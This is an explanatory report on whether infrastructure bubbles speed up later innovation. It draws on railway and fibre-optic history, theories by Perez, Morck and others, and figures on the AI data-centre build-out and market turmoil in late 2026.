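# Do infrastructure bubbles speed up later innovation? Railways, fibre and the AI build-out

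## What is claimed about bubbles, and how does it apply to AI?

An infrastructure bubble is a period in which investment in railways, cables, power stations or similar assets, and the share prices of the companies that build them, rise well above what later earnings justify. Such periods often end in an overbuild, which means more capacity than customers will pay for at a price that covers its full cost. The two usually occur together, but a company's shares can be far too expensive while all its equipment is in use, and a railway can lay too much track even when its shares are reasonably priced.

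Some writers on economics and technology argue that investors who lose money in an infrastructure bubble unintentionally subsidise the next phase of innovation. In their account, investors overbuild, and prices crash when the revenue fails to arrive. The owners and their lenders write off their losses, but the assets stay in use because tearing up a working cable, for example, would recover almost nothing. New businesses then buy or rent the capacity for less than it cost to build, which lets them try things that made no sense at the higher price.

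All of this depends on distinguishing the financial loss from the physical asset. Suppose a company borrows $80 million, adds $20 million of its shareholders' money and builds a data centre, a building full of computers that other firms use over the internet. The company goes bankrupt and a buyer takes the site for $30 million. Shareholders and lenders have lost $70 million between them, but the building still has the same machines and power connection. The buyer can survive on revenue that was too low for the first owner, because it needs to earn a return on $30 million instead of $100 million.

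A fall in share prices does none of this by itself. If the company's share price halves but it stays solvent, it still owns the data centre and can keep charging the same prices. The subsidy reaches other people only if the asset still works, somebody wants its output, and its owner (old or new) cuts the price.

### Where the claim came from

Daniel Gross, an American business journalist, popularised an early version of the idea in his 2007 book *Pop! Why Bubbles Are Great for the Economy*. Gisler and Sornette (2008), in *Bubbles in Society*, summarise his argument that in each bubble he surveyed, most investors did badly but businesses and consumers gained usable commercial infrastructure. The assets outlived their bankrupt owners and passed to firms with new business plans, lower costs and sounder finances. The economist Carlota Perez had already published a more ambitious theory in 2002,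 in which a crash separates the speculative first half of a technological revolution from the second half, when the technology spreads widely. Gross's argument requires only that a bubble leaves useful assets behind and that someone takes them over.

Gisler and Sornette themselves describe a different benefit. Their "pro-bubble hypothesis" is that collective over-enthusiasm makes a society less averse to risk, so people attempt things that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would rule out. Their main case is the Apollo programme, which had no bankrupt owners or cheap assets for sale. Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, in their 2024 book *Boom*, add that bubbles help coordinate investment. When one group invests in a particular vision of the future, others face less risk in building the parts that go with it. For instance, internet providers made online shops a better investment, and the shops gave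 people a reason to pay for internet access.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, combined both arguments and applied them to AI in November 2025. His article *The Benefits of Bubbles* credits the 1990s boom with fibre-optic cable that "basically existed for free" once its builders had gone bankrupt, and with a burst of parallel invention in browsers and server software. Thompson saw a difficulty with AI because so much of the money buys chips, which age much faster than cable. He put his hopes in power generation and chip factories.

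A crash affects the two benefits differently, though people who claim that bubbles help later innovation often conflate them. Leftover infrastructure becomes cheap only if investors lose money, while shared enthusiasm helps during the boom and ends with the crash.

Technology leaders have made looser versions of this claim. In October 2025 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, called the AI boom an industrial bubble and said that society would keep the inventions after investors had taken their losses. His precedent was biotechnology in the 1990s, when many companies failed but some valuable drugs survived. His argument is about inventions and has little to do with anyone buying capacity cheaply. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters in August 2025 that investors were overexcited about AI and that somebody would lose a phenomenal amount of money, but that he expected the whole economy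 to gain a great deal. Both men have a large stake in the building continuing, so their remarks shouldn't count as evidence for the idea, though they do show how widely it has spread.

### Faster than what?

Whether a bubble speeds up innovation depends on what it is compared with. The same bubble can look good compared with steady investment, where companies build at a moderate pace throughout and there is no boom, but bad compared with a boom that continues without a crash.

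Take an industry that builds units of computing capacity over six years, and assume for now that nothing wears out.

| Path | Units built per year, years 1–3 | Units built per year, years 4–6 | Total after year 3 | Total after year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady investment | 10 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Boom, then crash | 30 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Boom that continues | 30 | 30 | 90 | 180 |

After six years, the boom and crash have left 90 units. That is 50% more than the 60 that steady investment would have left, but 50% fewer than the 180 that a continued boom would have left.

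In the first comparison, all the extra capacity comes from the boom years. The crash adds no capacity, but it can lower the price of the 90 units that already exist. The second comparison therefore depends on whether cheaper access to those 90 units is worth more to later innovators than the 90 units that were never built. Whether capacity would also be cheap in a continued boom depends on how fast demand grows alongside it, which the table does not include.

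The example depends heavily on two assumptions, how long the units last and what "steady" means. If each unit lasts only three years, the totals after year six are 30 for steady investment, zero for the boom and crash, and 90 for the continued boom, so the boom and crash leaves fewer units than either alternative. If units last all six years, a steady builder who spent as much in total as the boom did would add 15 a year and also reach 90. The boom's advantage would then be that it reached 90 units after year three, when the steady builder had 45.

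The right comparison depends on who is asking. The first is for someone deciding whether to restrain a bubble before it starts, while someone asking in December 2026, several years into the AI boom, whether a crash would help or hurt mostly needs the second. The two are easily confused. It may well be true that the fibre would never have been laid without the bubble, but that is a point about booms and gives little reason to welcome the crash. A continued boom may not be possible either. If the money is going to run out regardless, the realistic alternative to a crash is a slowdown, which falls somewhere between the second and third rows of the table.

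### AI investment in late 2026

Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres. Their capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the capex plans that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft gave investors in October. They total $720–740 billion for 2026, up from a little over $640 billion in January. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The early signals for 2027 all point to higher spending, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely.

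Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), which includes Oracle, projects capital spending of more than $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020. That would exceed the five companies' operating cash flow for the first time. The bond manager PIMCO's estimate, cited in Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026), is slightly lower. It expects capital spending to absorb about 94 per cent of the largest cloud companies' operating cash flow this year and next, up from 40 per cent in 2023. On either estimate, these companies can no longer fund much more growth in spending from the cash they generate.

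Company capex figures cover worldwide spending, so they don't convert directly into a share of the US economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) measures US spending on data centres, and on the computers and communications equipment that fill them, at about 2½ per cent of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. That is already more than the telecom and fibre boom reached. Companies were buying computers before the AI boom, so not all of this spending is on AI. The part above the 2015–2022 trend was 1.3 per cent of GDP in the third quarter.

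Van Nieuwerburgh gives a larger figure, 3.63 per cent of GDP a year, which would put AI ahead of the American canal, railway, electrification, highway and telecom booms. This is a projected average for 2025–2032 and assumes that builders finish 183 gigawatts of US capacity by the end of that period. However, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an estimate from the research firm Bernstein that only about 35 per cent of the planned US pipeline is credible, although the two may not be counting the same projects. Furman's figure is safer to use for the current situation.

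Revenue is growing very fast from a much lower base. According to Global Rift, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $4.6 billion in 2025, $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and almost $17 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI's revenue tripled to $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when it also burned $3.7 billion in cash. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and that Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48 per cent. Adding these figures together would count some money twice, because the AI labs pay much of what they earn to the cloud companies.

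Revenue doesn't have to cover capex in the same quarter, since the assets last for years, but the gap is wide over longer periods too. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI providers will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn no more than $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Gartner puts the shortfall at $4.9 trillion if data-centre owners are also to cover their other costs and make a decent return. The exact figures deserve little trust, because they are forecasts of a market that has changed size several times over in two years.

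AI shares fell sharply in the autumn. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13 per cent in a day at the end of October after missing analysts' forecasts, although its cloud business was booming. The wider market had its worst day on 5 November. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) records a 5.5 per cent fall in the Nasdaq Composite, which left the index nearly 12 per cent below the record it set on 6 October.

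The neoclouds did even worse. These newer companies mainly rent out AI chips, often bought with borrowed money. Two of the best known, CoreWeave and Nebius, had lost at least half their market value that month, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). Schmedders (2026) writes in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* that companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion in value between June and mid-November, before a rally at the end of November. Investors were still willing to fund AI, though. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the largest in history.

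The immediate trigger for the November fall was the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which investors feared would stall construction, though Reuters also describes long-standing worries about financing and returns. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that possible pauses put about 30 per cent of the US capacity due in 2028 at risk. This fits the chain badly, because if local opposition stops data centres from going up, shareholders lose money and less capacity gets built, leaving no surplus for anyone to buy cheaply.

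Borrowing has also become harder, which may matter more than share prices because debt pays for about a third of AI capex. Mills reports that companies worldwide issued $23 billion of AI-related debt in September, down from $113 billion in June. Buyers of some CoreWeave bonds were demanding yields above 15 per cent, a sign of serious doubt about repayment. Part of the doubt comes from the length of CoreWeave's contracts. It leases its data centres for 15 years or more, Parekh notes, and rents the capacity to customers for shorter terms, so it would still owe rent if those customers left.

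Companies can still borrow to fund the AI build-out. According to Global Rift, the four big hyperscalers and Oracle have borrowed $326 billion in 2026, triple the previous year's total. Even riskier borrowers have so far mostly faced higher borrowing costs rather than a loss of funding. In *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, the Chinese financial journalist 董 cites reporting from The Information that all four high-yield data-centre bonds sold since July went for less than face value, compared with three of the previous ten, but that no developer had had to withdraw a major deal.

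Newer financing structures also place much of the potential loss, from the start, on parties other than the company using the asset. Schmedders describes Hyperion, a huge data centre in Louisiana that will serve Meta. Meta owns 20 per cent of the venture behind it, and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own the rest. The venture borrowed roughly $27 billion, around 90 per cent of the project's value, and expects only $1.12 of available cash for each dollar of debt payments due. Meta can end its lease every four years, but must cover part of the shortfall if the site then sells below an agreed floor. A crash could therefore affect Meta, the Blue Owl funds and the lenders differently.

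By early December 2026, AI had reached the second link in the chain at most. Prices had fallen a long way, but construction was still growing and large write-offs had only been forecast. Gartner thinks companies may have to write down more than $4 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2032 if they keep investing at the current pace. It also expects more than 80 per cent of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030, which would roughly match the change of owners in the chain.

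Furman has simulated a full reversal, in which both the building boom and the gains in AI shares disappear. Using the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy, he estimates that this would reduce US growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, well short of a recession. The effect is small largely because the United States imports most of the equipment. Furman cautions that this is the output of one model, and Schmedders suggests why the outcome could be worse. Many apparently separate investments depend on the same few customers, so if one customer cut its spending plans, lenders could pull back from all those investments at once.

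### Is it a bubble?

People disagree about this partly because they use the word differently. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a paper dated May, start from a standard definition in financial economics. The price of an asset, *P*, is the sum of two parts:

*P* = *F* + *B*

Here *F* is the fundamental value, meaning what the asset's expected future cash is worth today after allowing for delay and risk, and *B* is the rest of the price. If *B* is large, people are paying mainly because they expect to resell at a higher price. Nobody can observe *F*, so analysts have to estimate it. Wang and Chen measure "residual exuberance" as log *P* minus the log of that estimate. A share that trades at twice its estimated value scores log 2, or about 0.69. That score could be due to a bubble, or to the analyst underestimating how much AI companies will earn.

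Because no single test can separate those two explanations, Wang and Chen propose combining several, including statistical checks for explosive price growth, measures of hype, and calculations of whether capital spending will pay for itself. They assess parts of the industry separately and describe the overall picture as "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". In their view, the bubble-like parts include highly valued private developers of AI models, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects, while the largest listed infrastructure companies have real revenue and high margins.

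Dividing the question by layers seems sensible, but the paper is weaker evidence than "multi-method" might suggest. It is mainly a review of existing evidence and a design for future tests, and it predates the autumn. The division bears on the wider claim because failures in different layers would leave different things behind. A failed data-centre developer would leave a building and a power connection, while a failed application company would leave some code and some experienced engineers.

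The best evidence against a bubble is that customers still want more than the industry can supply. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's finance chief Amy Hood said in October 2026. That rules out a general overbuild now. It is much weaker evidence about 2028, when the capacity companies are now ordering will come into service. Under the definition at the start of this section, only later earnings can show whether this is a bubble.

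Thompson follows the AI industry closely, and his changes of mind show how hard it is to judge whether it is in a bubble. In November 2025 he wrote that "this is a bubble", citing OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of infrastructure deals against $13 billion of reported revenue. In March 2026 he denied that it was. By August he believed in AI but was unsure that the funding would last until it paid off, according to a podcast interview reported by 龙 in *AI热潮的终局，是19世纪铁路泡沫？*. He said technology companies had used up their free cash flow, then strained the debt markets within about a year, and had begun to turn to shareholders for more money. Nineteenth-century railway builders had the same problem, he said, because their lines took decades to pay off and their debts fell due much sooner. He expected AI to continue even if the money ran out, and thought surplus electricity was the most likely thing to be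 left over.

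## How can investors' losses make later innovation cheaper?

A railway company may well fail if its debts fall due before its traffic arrives, but its trains can keep running. The money it spent on track is a sunk cost, which it can't recover, so the trains are worth running as long as they bring in more than they cost to run. The operating-cost floor is the price below which running them loses money. When an asset is expensive to build and cheap to run, that floor is far below the price its builders were counting on.

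### From sunk cost to cheap capacity

The American economist Arthur Hadley worked through the consequences in *Railroad Transportation* (1885). His imaginary railway carries 100,000 tons a month at 25 cents a ton, of which 10 cents covers running the trains and handling the freight, 5 cents covers repairs and general expenses, and 10 cents covers interest on the cost of construction. Another company then builds a parallel line and offers 20 cents, and the two undercut each other until the rate reaches 11 cents. The old railway keeps carrying freight, even though it now loses 14 cents a ton. It would lose 15 cents on every ton it turned away, because it must pay for interest, repairs and general expenses either way.

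Either railway can keep running at 11 cents for a while, because that covers the 10 cents it spends on running trains. But a line that never earns the other 5 cents will eventually wear out, so a railway that is meant to last needs closer to 15 cents.

Hadley saw the same thing in American pig iron. The price rose from about $33 a ton in 1870, roughly the cost of production, to almost $54 in September 1872, and output grew by half. By 1878 the average price was under $18. Ironmakers kept their furnaces lit because letting them go out would have ruined the business, and they sold millions of tons below cost for six years.

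This kind of competition continues after a bankruptcy and can become fiercer. A bankrupt railway in Hadley's day had stopped paying interest and could borrow for repairs under a court's supervision, so it would take freight at almost any rate that covered wages and coal. Its solvent rivals had to match that rate or lose the freight.

Bankruptcy does change the debt. Heavy debts discourage a company from spending on repairs or improvements, because much of the gain would go to its existing lenders. Once a court has wiped out those debts, or a new owner has bought the asset without them, the repairs or improvements can be worth making again.

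Suppose a company builds a cable for $100 million that can carry 10 million units of traffic a year. Running it costs $3 million a year, whoever owns it. Each year, the owner also needs 12 per cent of what it paid for the cable, to earn a return and to cover the cable eventually wearing out. The company fails, and a buyer pays $20 million for the cable.

| | Price paid for the cable | Return and wear, per year | Running cost, per year | Price needed per unit |
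|---|---|---|---|---|
| First owner | $100 million | $12 million | $3 million | $1.50 |
| Second owner | $20 million | $2.4 million | $3 million | $0.54 |
| Operating-cost floor | – | – | $3 million | $0.30 |

The second owner can charge 64 per cent less than the first and still earn a normal return. If the cable cost $12 million a year to run, the first owner would need to charge $2.40 and the second $1.44, only 40 per cent less, although the first investors would have lost the same $80 million. The prices in the table apply only if the cable is full. At half that traffic, the second owner would need to charge $1.08.

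The new owner can charge 54 cents but doesn't have to. Buyers offered only $20 million because they expected prices to stay low, so the cheap sale is partly a result of the glut. If demand recovers soon after the sale, the new owner can charge $1.50 and keep the difference. Customers get the saving when owners with spare capacity compete for their business. The resale makes the low price sustainable, because the new owner can afford upkeep at a price that would have left the old owner unable to pay its lenders.

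A resale at 20 per cent of cost is low but not extraordinary. Bankrupt US companies must estimate what their assets would fetch in a liquidation, and Kermani and Ma (2022) collected these estimates in *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*. In the average industry, fixed assets such as buildings and machines would fetch 35 per cent of their book value (cost less depreciation). The figure was over 60 per cent in transport services and under 10 per cent in personal services. Estimates were lower for assets that were hard to move, made to order or quick to wear out.

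How much a low price helps later users depends on why the price is low. A buried cable is cheap but still works, whereas a machine that suits only one customer, or has a year of life left, is cheap because it isn't much use.

Prices also fall further when a whole industry is in trouble. *Does Industry-Wide Distress Affect Defaulted Firms* found that creditors recovered less when other companies in the industry were short of cash too, particularly if no other industry could easily use the assets. That discount is a bargain for anyone who still has money. But companies that defaulted in a distressed industry also spent longer in bankruptcy, and they were more likely to emerge restructured than to find a buyer. A restructured company carries on with smaller debts and keeps its assets, so no newcomer gets them.

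### How long does a glut last?

Capacity stays cheap only until demand catches up. Let *K* be the capacity in place when building stops, and *D* the amount that customers use at that point. Demand then grows at a rate *g*, while capacity decays at a rate *d* as equipment wears out. After *t* years, demand is *D*e^(*gt*) and capacity is *K*e^(−*dt*). The glut ends when the two are equal, which happens after

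*t* = ln(*K*/*D*) / (*g* + *d*) years.

Both rates are continuous, so demand that doubles every year has a *g* of ln 2, or about 0.69. The cases below are illustrations, not estimates for real industries.

| Case | *K*/*D* | Demand growth | Decay per year | Length of glut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huge surplus, durable assets | 20 | Doubles yearly | 4% | 4.1 years |
| Modest surplus, short-lived assets | 2 | Doubles yearly | 25% | 9 months |
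| Modest surplus, durable assets, slow demand | 2 | 5% a year | 2% | 9.9 years |

The short-lived assets' glut lasts nine months rather than four years mostly because the surplus is smaller. If those assets decayed at only 4 per cent a year, the glut would still last just 11 months, because doubling demand shortens it far more than wear does. Durability becomes important when demand grows slowly. In the slow-demand case, raising decay from 2 to 25 per cent a year would cut the glut from almost ten years to a little over two.

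The formula assumes that price doesn't affect demand, which is a serious simplification because low prices are supposed to attract new users. In the cable example, the price could fall from $1.50 to $0.30. Suppose customers would use five times as much at the lower price. Capacity that was 20 times demand at $1.50 is then only four times demand at $0.30. The price would start to rise above $0.30 after about 1.9 years, but it wouldn't get back to $1.50, where building new cables pays again, until year 4.1. So a period of very low prices may end early because those prices increase use.

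Upgrades that raise the output of old assets make a glut last longer. If they raise it at a rate *u*, the formula becomes

*t* = ln(*K*/*D*) / (*g* + *d* − *u*).

Fibre-optic cable is the standard example of infrastructure that can be upgraded after it is built, because better equipment at each end lets the same glass carry far more data. With upgrades of 30 per cent a year, the huge surplus in the table would last 6.9 years instead of 4.1. If the upgrade rate *u* were larger than *g* + *d*, the surplus would never run out. A single tenfold improvement at the start would instead add about three years.

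Improvements that come only with new equipment have the opposite effect. An old machine is worth switching off, even if it still works, once a new one can cover its full cost at a price below the old one's running cost. This is a particular worry with AI chips because they use a lot of electricity.

Owners can also end the period of low prices themselves. Hadley expected a price war to last until the equipment wore out or the railways formed a pool, an agreement to divide the traffic or the earnings. "Parallel roads do not lower rates permanently," he wrote, "but they make havoc with profits." During the war, customers with only one railway nearby could end up paying more, because companies used them to make up for losses on competitive routes. On this account, an overbuild lowers prices for some customers for only a few years, though that may be enough for a new business to get started.

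### When is building early worth it?

Investors' losses are a poor measure of what an overbuild costs society. The cable's first investors lost $80 million, but some of that value went to the buyer and its customers. The labour and materials used to build the cable were a real cost to society. But if people would eventually have needed the cable anyway, the only waste was in building it too early.

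Suppose builders spend $100 billion on capacity three years before anyone needs it, with interest at 5 per cent and decay at 4 per cent a year. The idle capital costs 9 per cent a year, or roughly $27 billion over the three years ($31 billion with compounding). Building early benefits society if the spillovers, meaning the benefits that go to people other than the investors, are worth more than this during the years gained. With *I* for the amount invested, *r* for the interest rate and *S* for the spillovers per year, the condition is

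*S* > (*r* + *d*) × *I*.

In this illustration, the spillovers would have to exceed $9 billion a year.

They would have to be much larger if construction were getting cheaper. Suppose equipment prices halved over three years. The early builders would have spent $115 billion including interest, and their capacity would have decayed to what $88 billion originally bought. A builder who waited could buy that capacity for $44 billion, so building early would have cost $71 billion, rather than $27 billion with steady prices. Mistakes also raise the cost. Even with steady prices, if nobody ever needed 30 per cent of the capacity, society would lose the $30 billion spent on it, plus about $19 billion for building the rest too soon.

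This calculation compares a boom with steady investment, and a crash affects it only through prices. While capacity is idle, a price near the running cost is good for society, because owners then serve everyone who values the service at more than it costs to provide. A crash that lowers prices to that level can increase the spillovers from existing infrastructure, but it also prevents whatever a continued boom would have built and may damage the wider economy.

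### Can bubbles make up for too little innovation?

The main reason to expect large spillovers is that inventors capture only part of the benefit of their inventions. Alexander Graham Bell earned a decent return on the telephone, but other people made far more by finding uses for it. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles*, puts the return on corporate research and development (R&D) at 10 to 15 per cent for the company that pays for it, and well over 40 per cent for society. A company that needs a 12 per cent return will turn down a project that would earn it 8 per cent, even if society would gain 40 per cent.

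Governments could try to close this gap with patents and subsidies, but Morck thinks both often work badly. Strong patents can block follow-on inventions, and officials struggle to pick the right projects. A mania funds new technology without anyone having to pick well. Nobody has the data to value a truly new technology, so investors copy those who seem to be succeeding. Rising share prices draw in more people, and companies that a careful investor would have refused get funded. Many investors then lose their money, but the technology remains. Morck calls this a Kindleberger cycle, after the economist Charles Kindleberger, who described recurring manias, panics and crashes. Morck suggests that economies prone to such cycles may have outcompeted the others.

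Morck thinks the benefits of the boom itself may outweigh the harm from the crash, and cheap second-hand assets aren't central to his case.

His historical evidence is weaker than his theory. He lists technologies that survived crashes, from canals to the internet, but the list can't show that they would have arrived later without a mania. A comparison with France is more useful. France restrained share speculation after the crash of 1720, and by 1852 it had only 750 miles of telegraph wire, while telegraphs and railways already spanned Britain. The two countries differed in many other ways, though, so the contrast is only suggestive.

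Morck's figures for the returns to R&D are averages, but the extra projects funded in a bubble may be worse than average, and much of the money in an infrastructure boom goes to construction. He does cite evidence that R&D rises more than capital investment during bubbles, but this supports the argument more strongly for technology companies than for a duplicate railway line.

Morck admits that economists have rarely compared the gains with the losses. *Speculative Growth, Overreaction, and the Welfare Cost of Technology-Driven Bubbles* (Lansing, 2012) is one of the few attempts. According to Morck, it implies that the benefits of a technology bubble outweigh its costs if the social return is more than 2.5 times the private return. A social return of 40 per cent and a private return of 15 per cent would just meet this condition.

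Lansing himself is much less encouraging. In his model, a bubble raises average investment, which helps if the economy was investing too little, but it also makes investment swing up and down, and rapid changes are expensive. Bubbles leave people better off only if underinvestment is severe and people don't mind risk much. At higher levels of risk aversion, the cost typically exceeds 1 per cent of consumption every year, and 1 per cent was about $855 per US household in 2009. A large gap between private and social returns is therefore not enough to support Morck's argument, because people must also be fairly tolerant of risk.

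A recent model in *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles* (Hirano, Kishi and Toda, 2026) ties the bubble more closely to research. It covers technologies that keep improving and that many industries can use, such as electricity and computing. Early on, new knowledge raises the productivity of knowledge-intensive work faster than that of unskilled work. Under certain assumptions, including fairly low risk aversion, share prices then grow faster than dividends and a bubble must form, even though every investor knows it will eventually collapse. It collapses when the technology matures and its benefits spread more evenly.

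Skilled workers in the model can either produce goods for a wage or do research, which lets them found companies and sell the shares. A share's price is again the sum of a fundamental value *F* and a bubble *B*. Hirano and colleagues isolate the bubble's effect by varying χ, the fraction of *B* that founders receive, so each new share brings them *F* + χ*B*. As χ rises from 0 to 1, more skilled workers move into research and the stock of knowledge grows faster. Current output and unskilled wages fall because fewer skilled workers produce goods. The extra knowledge remains after the bubble collapses and can keep output and wages higher.

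In the model, the collapse contributes nothing to this. Research slows once it happens, and the later it comes, the more knowledge the economy takes into the next period. The model leaves out idle infrastructure, so it can't capture any benefit from cheap capacity. The experiment with χ covers a single period and holds other prices fixed, and Hirano and colleagues make no claim about whether people are better off overall.

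Like the researchers in the model, many of the people who joined real booms could have done other work. In *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (2021), Hombert and Matray used French records to follow skilled workers who started their careers in the late 1990s, a third of whom joined the information and communication technology sector. Those who joined it earned 5 per cent more at first than similar people who started elsewhere, but 6 per cent less fifteen years later. Neither job losses nor lasting weak demand for the sector's services explained the gap. In a later version, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2026), they attribute it to skills that went out of date unusually fast. They also find that funding went disproportionately to the firms whose workers later lost the most productivity.

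Lower wages don't prove that society lost out, since other people may have benefited from what these workers built. But a boom evidently uses up talent as well as money, and nobody can buy outdated skills cheaply and reuse them.

Share prices can also steer money towards the wrong projects. *How Speculation Affects the Market and Outcome-Based Values of Innovation* (Haddad, Ho and Loualiche, 2022) examined more than a million patents from 1926 to 2010. During bubbles, a new patent raised its owner's share price by 40 per cent more than usual, but its effect on the owner's later profits was no larger than usual. Rivals' share prices barely moved, even though the patent still hurt their profits. Haddad and colleagues think each investor was backing a favourite company and paying little attention to its competitors, which would encourage too many companies to attempt the same thing.

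Morck could accept most of this. He expects manias to spread money indiscriminately, but thinks that may still be better than investing carefully but too little. This seems plausible for research, because its social returns are so high. It seems less plausible for a second cable along the same route, unless cheap capacity leads somebody to use it in a new way.

### What the mechanism needs

The asset needs to last long enough for new users to find it and build on it. The years of cheap access matter more than the size of the investors' losses. If half of a $100 billion investment goes into equipment that is obsolete within three years, later users can inherit little more than the other half.

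It also needs a low running cost. Bankruptcy can wipe out the debt on a cable or a data centre, but the owner still has to pay for electricity, and new equipment may do the same work for less.

An asset with many possible uses is more helpful to later businesses because the original plan has usually failed by the time a new owner takes over. An ordinary building or a power connection can serve a different business, while equipment made for one customer often can't. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) similarly suggests that a data centre might stay useful after an AI downturn even if its processors, power contracts or location lost much of their value.

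Outsiders must be able to get access on reasonable terms. Hadley describes how Standard Oil's arrangements with railways and pipelines left independent refiners unable to compete, however much transport there was. An owner with spare capacity might likewise keep it for its own projects, or buy up rivals until it faces no pressure to cut prices.

Finally, demand has to grow while there is still surplus capacity. If it grows at once, there is no glut and nobody gets a discount. But the surplus also shrinks as capacity decays, even if demand never grows. With decay of 25 per cent a year, capacity that starts at twice what customers need falls to match demand in less than three years, without any new users having benefited.

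## Do technological revolutions need a crash before they spread?

Morck's argument does not imply that the crash itself is necessary. In her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, Carlota Perez comes much closer to saying that it is, and she puts a crash in the middle of every technological revolution.

Perez defines a technological revolution as a group of connected innovations that can change how the whole economy works. It usually includes new infrastructure and an input so cheap that every industry comes to rely on it, such as coal, steel, oil or microchips. She counts five since 1771 and thinks each lasts 50 to 60 years.

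The installation period lasts two or three decades. It starts with irruption, when investors move money out of old industries and into new ones, and ends in frenzy, when share prices no longer reflect what companies earn. A crash follows, then a turning point of recession and reform. The remaining decades are the deployment period. In its synergy phase, the technology spreads through the whole economy and growth is steadier. In maturity, improvements become rare and investors start looking for the next revolution.

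*Technological roots and structural implications of the double bubble* (Perez, 2009) dates each technological revolution from one conspicuous innovation, such as Ford's Model T in 1908 or Intel's microprocessor in 1971.

| Revolution | Start | Bubble | Crash | Years from start to crash | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisation and canals | 1771 | Canal mania | 1793 | 22 | "Great British Leap" |
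| Steam and railways | 1829 | Railway mania | 1847 | 18 | Victorian boom |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875 | Railways, ports and telegraphs abroad, financed mainly from London | 1890–93 | 15–18 | Belle Époque, Progressive Era |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | Roaring twenties | 1929 | 21 | Post-war boom |
| Information technology | 1971 | Internet mania, then the financial boom of the 2000s | 2000 and 2007–08 | 29 and 36–37 | "A sustainable global Knowledge Society boom?" |

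The question mark in the last row is hers.

### Why would a network need a bubble?

Perez's reason is that a new network usually has to cover most of a country before it is much use. It therefore costs a great deal at the start and takes years to earn a profit, which puts off investors who want dividends. In a bubble, people buy shares to resell them quickly at a higher price, so the long wait for profits does not put them off.

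Suppose connecting a town to a network costs $10 million a year, including a normal return on the money invested, and each pair of connected towns brings in $2.5 million a year. With *n* towns there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five towns would cost $50 million a year and earn $25 million. The network would break even at nine towns and make money at ten, when it would earn $112.5 million against costs of $100 million. A company that waited for each new connection to pay for itself before adding another would give up long before reaching that size.

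Real traffic is less evenly spread than this. A line between two big cities can be profitable from the start, and its profits can fund the branches. A network can also be built without a bubble if someone can bear losses for several years. Perez's examples of market-widening infrastructure include the postal system and highways, which governments mostly paid for. Her argument is strongest where no government is willing to build the network, so private investors have to.

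She also has a good explanation of why investors become so confident. After 20 or 30 years of experiments, engineers know what they can build. Canal builders, for example, could rightly promise to connect almost any two rivers. Investors then wrongly assume that commercial success is just as certain, even though rivals are crowding in and profits are getting harder to predict.

By the peak of the internet boom, share prices were very high relative to profits. Technology companies' share of the US stock market's value rose from 12 per cent in 1997 to 35 per cent in 2000, and the average price on the Nasdaq exchange passed 200 times earnings. Profits outside the financial sector were roughly flat between 1996 and 2000.

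### What does the crash change?

Perez argues that most of the network already exists by the time of the crash, and that the crash matters because it changes who directs investment. During installation, "financial capital" is in charge, meaning investors who move money quickly between industries in search of gains. These investors are good at taking money out of old industries, but companies that have to please them every quarter avoid long projects, including many that would spread the new technology to the rest of the economy. Companies that reinvest their profits in better products and bigger markets, which Perez calls "production capital", are more patient.

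Her evidence includes American figures from the post-war boom. In 1947, investment by private companies and households in fixed assets such as buildings and machines was 80 per cent larger than the total flow of money through the credit markets. In 1969 it was still about 40 per cent larger. In the 2000s, credit flows surged but fixed investment did not. These figures fit her account, but they don't show that the crash of 1929 caused the post-war pattern, since a depression and a world war came between the crash and the boom.

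Control does not change hands automatically after a crash. In a passage from the 2002 book quoted by Stratechery, Perez writes that a golden age "can follow, depending on the institutional and social choices made". Recession and public anger press governments to regulate finance, and governments then have to make some uses of the new technology more profitable than others. In *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?* (2017), on her project site The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions, she describes how this worked for mass production. New suburbs created demand for cars and household goods, the welfare state let workers keep buying in hard times, and Cold War military orders supported industry.

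The network argument depends on this report's comparison between a boom and steady investment, while the argument about control depends on its comparison between a crash and a continuing boom. The two arguments need separate evidence, because a bubble might well be the quickest way to build a network even if governments could regulate finance well without waiting for a crash.

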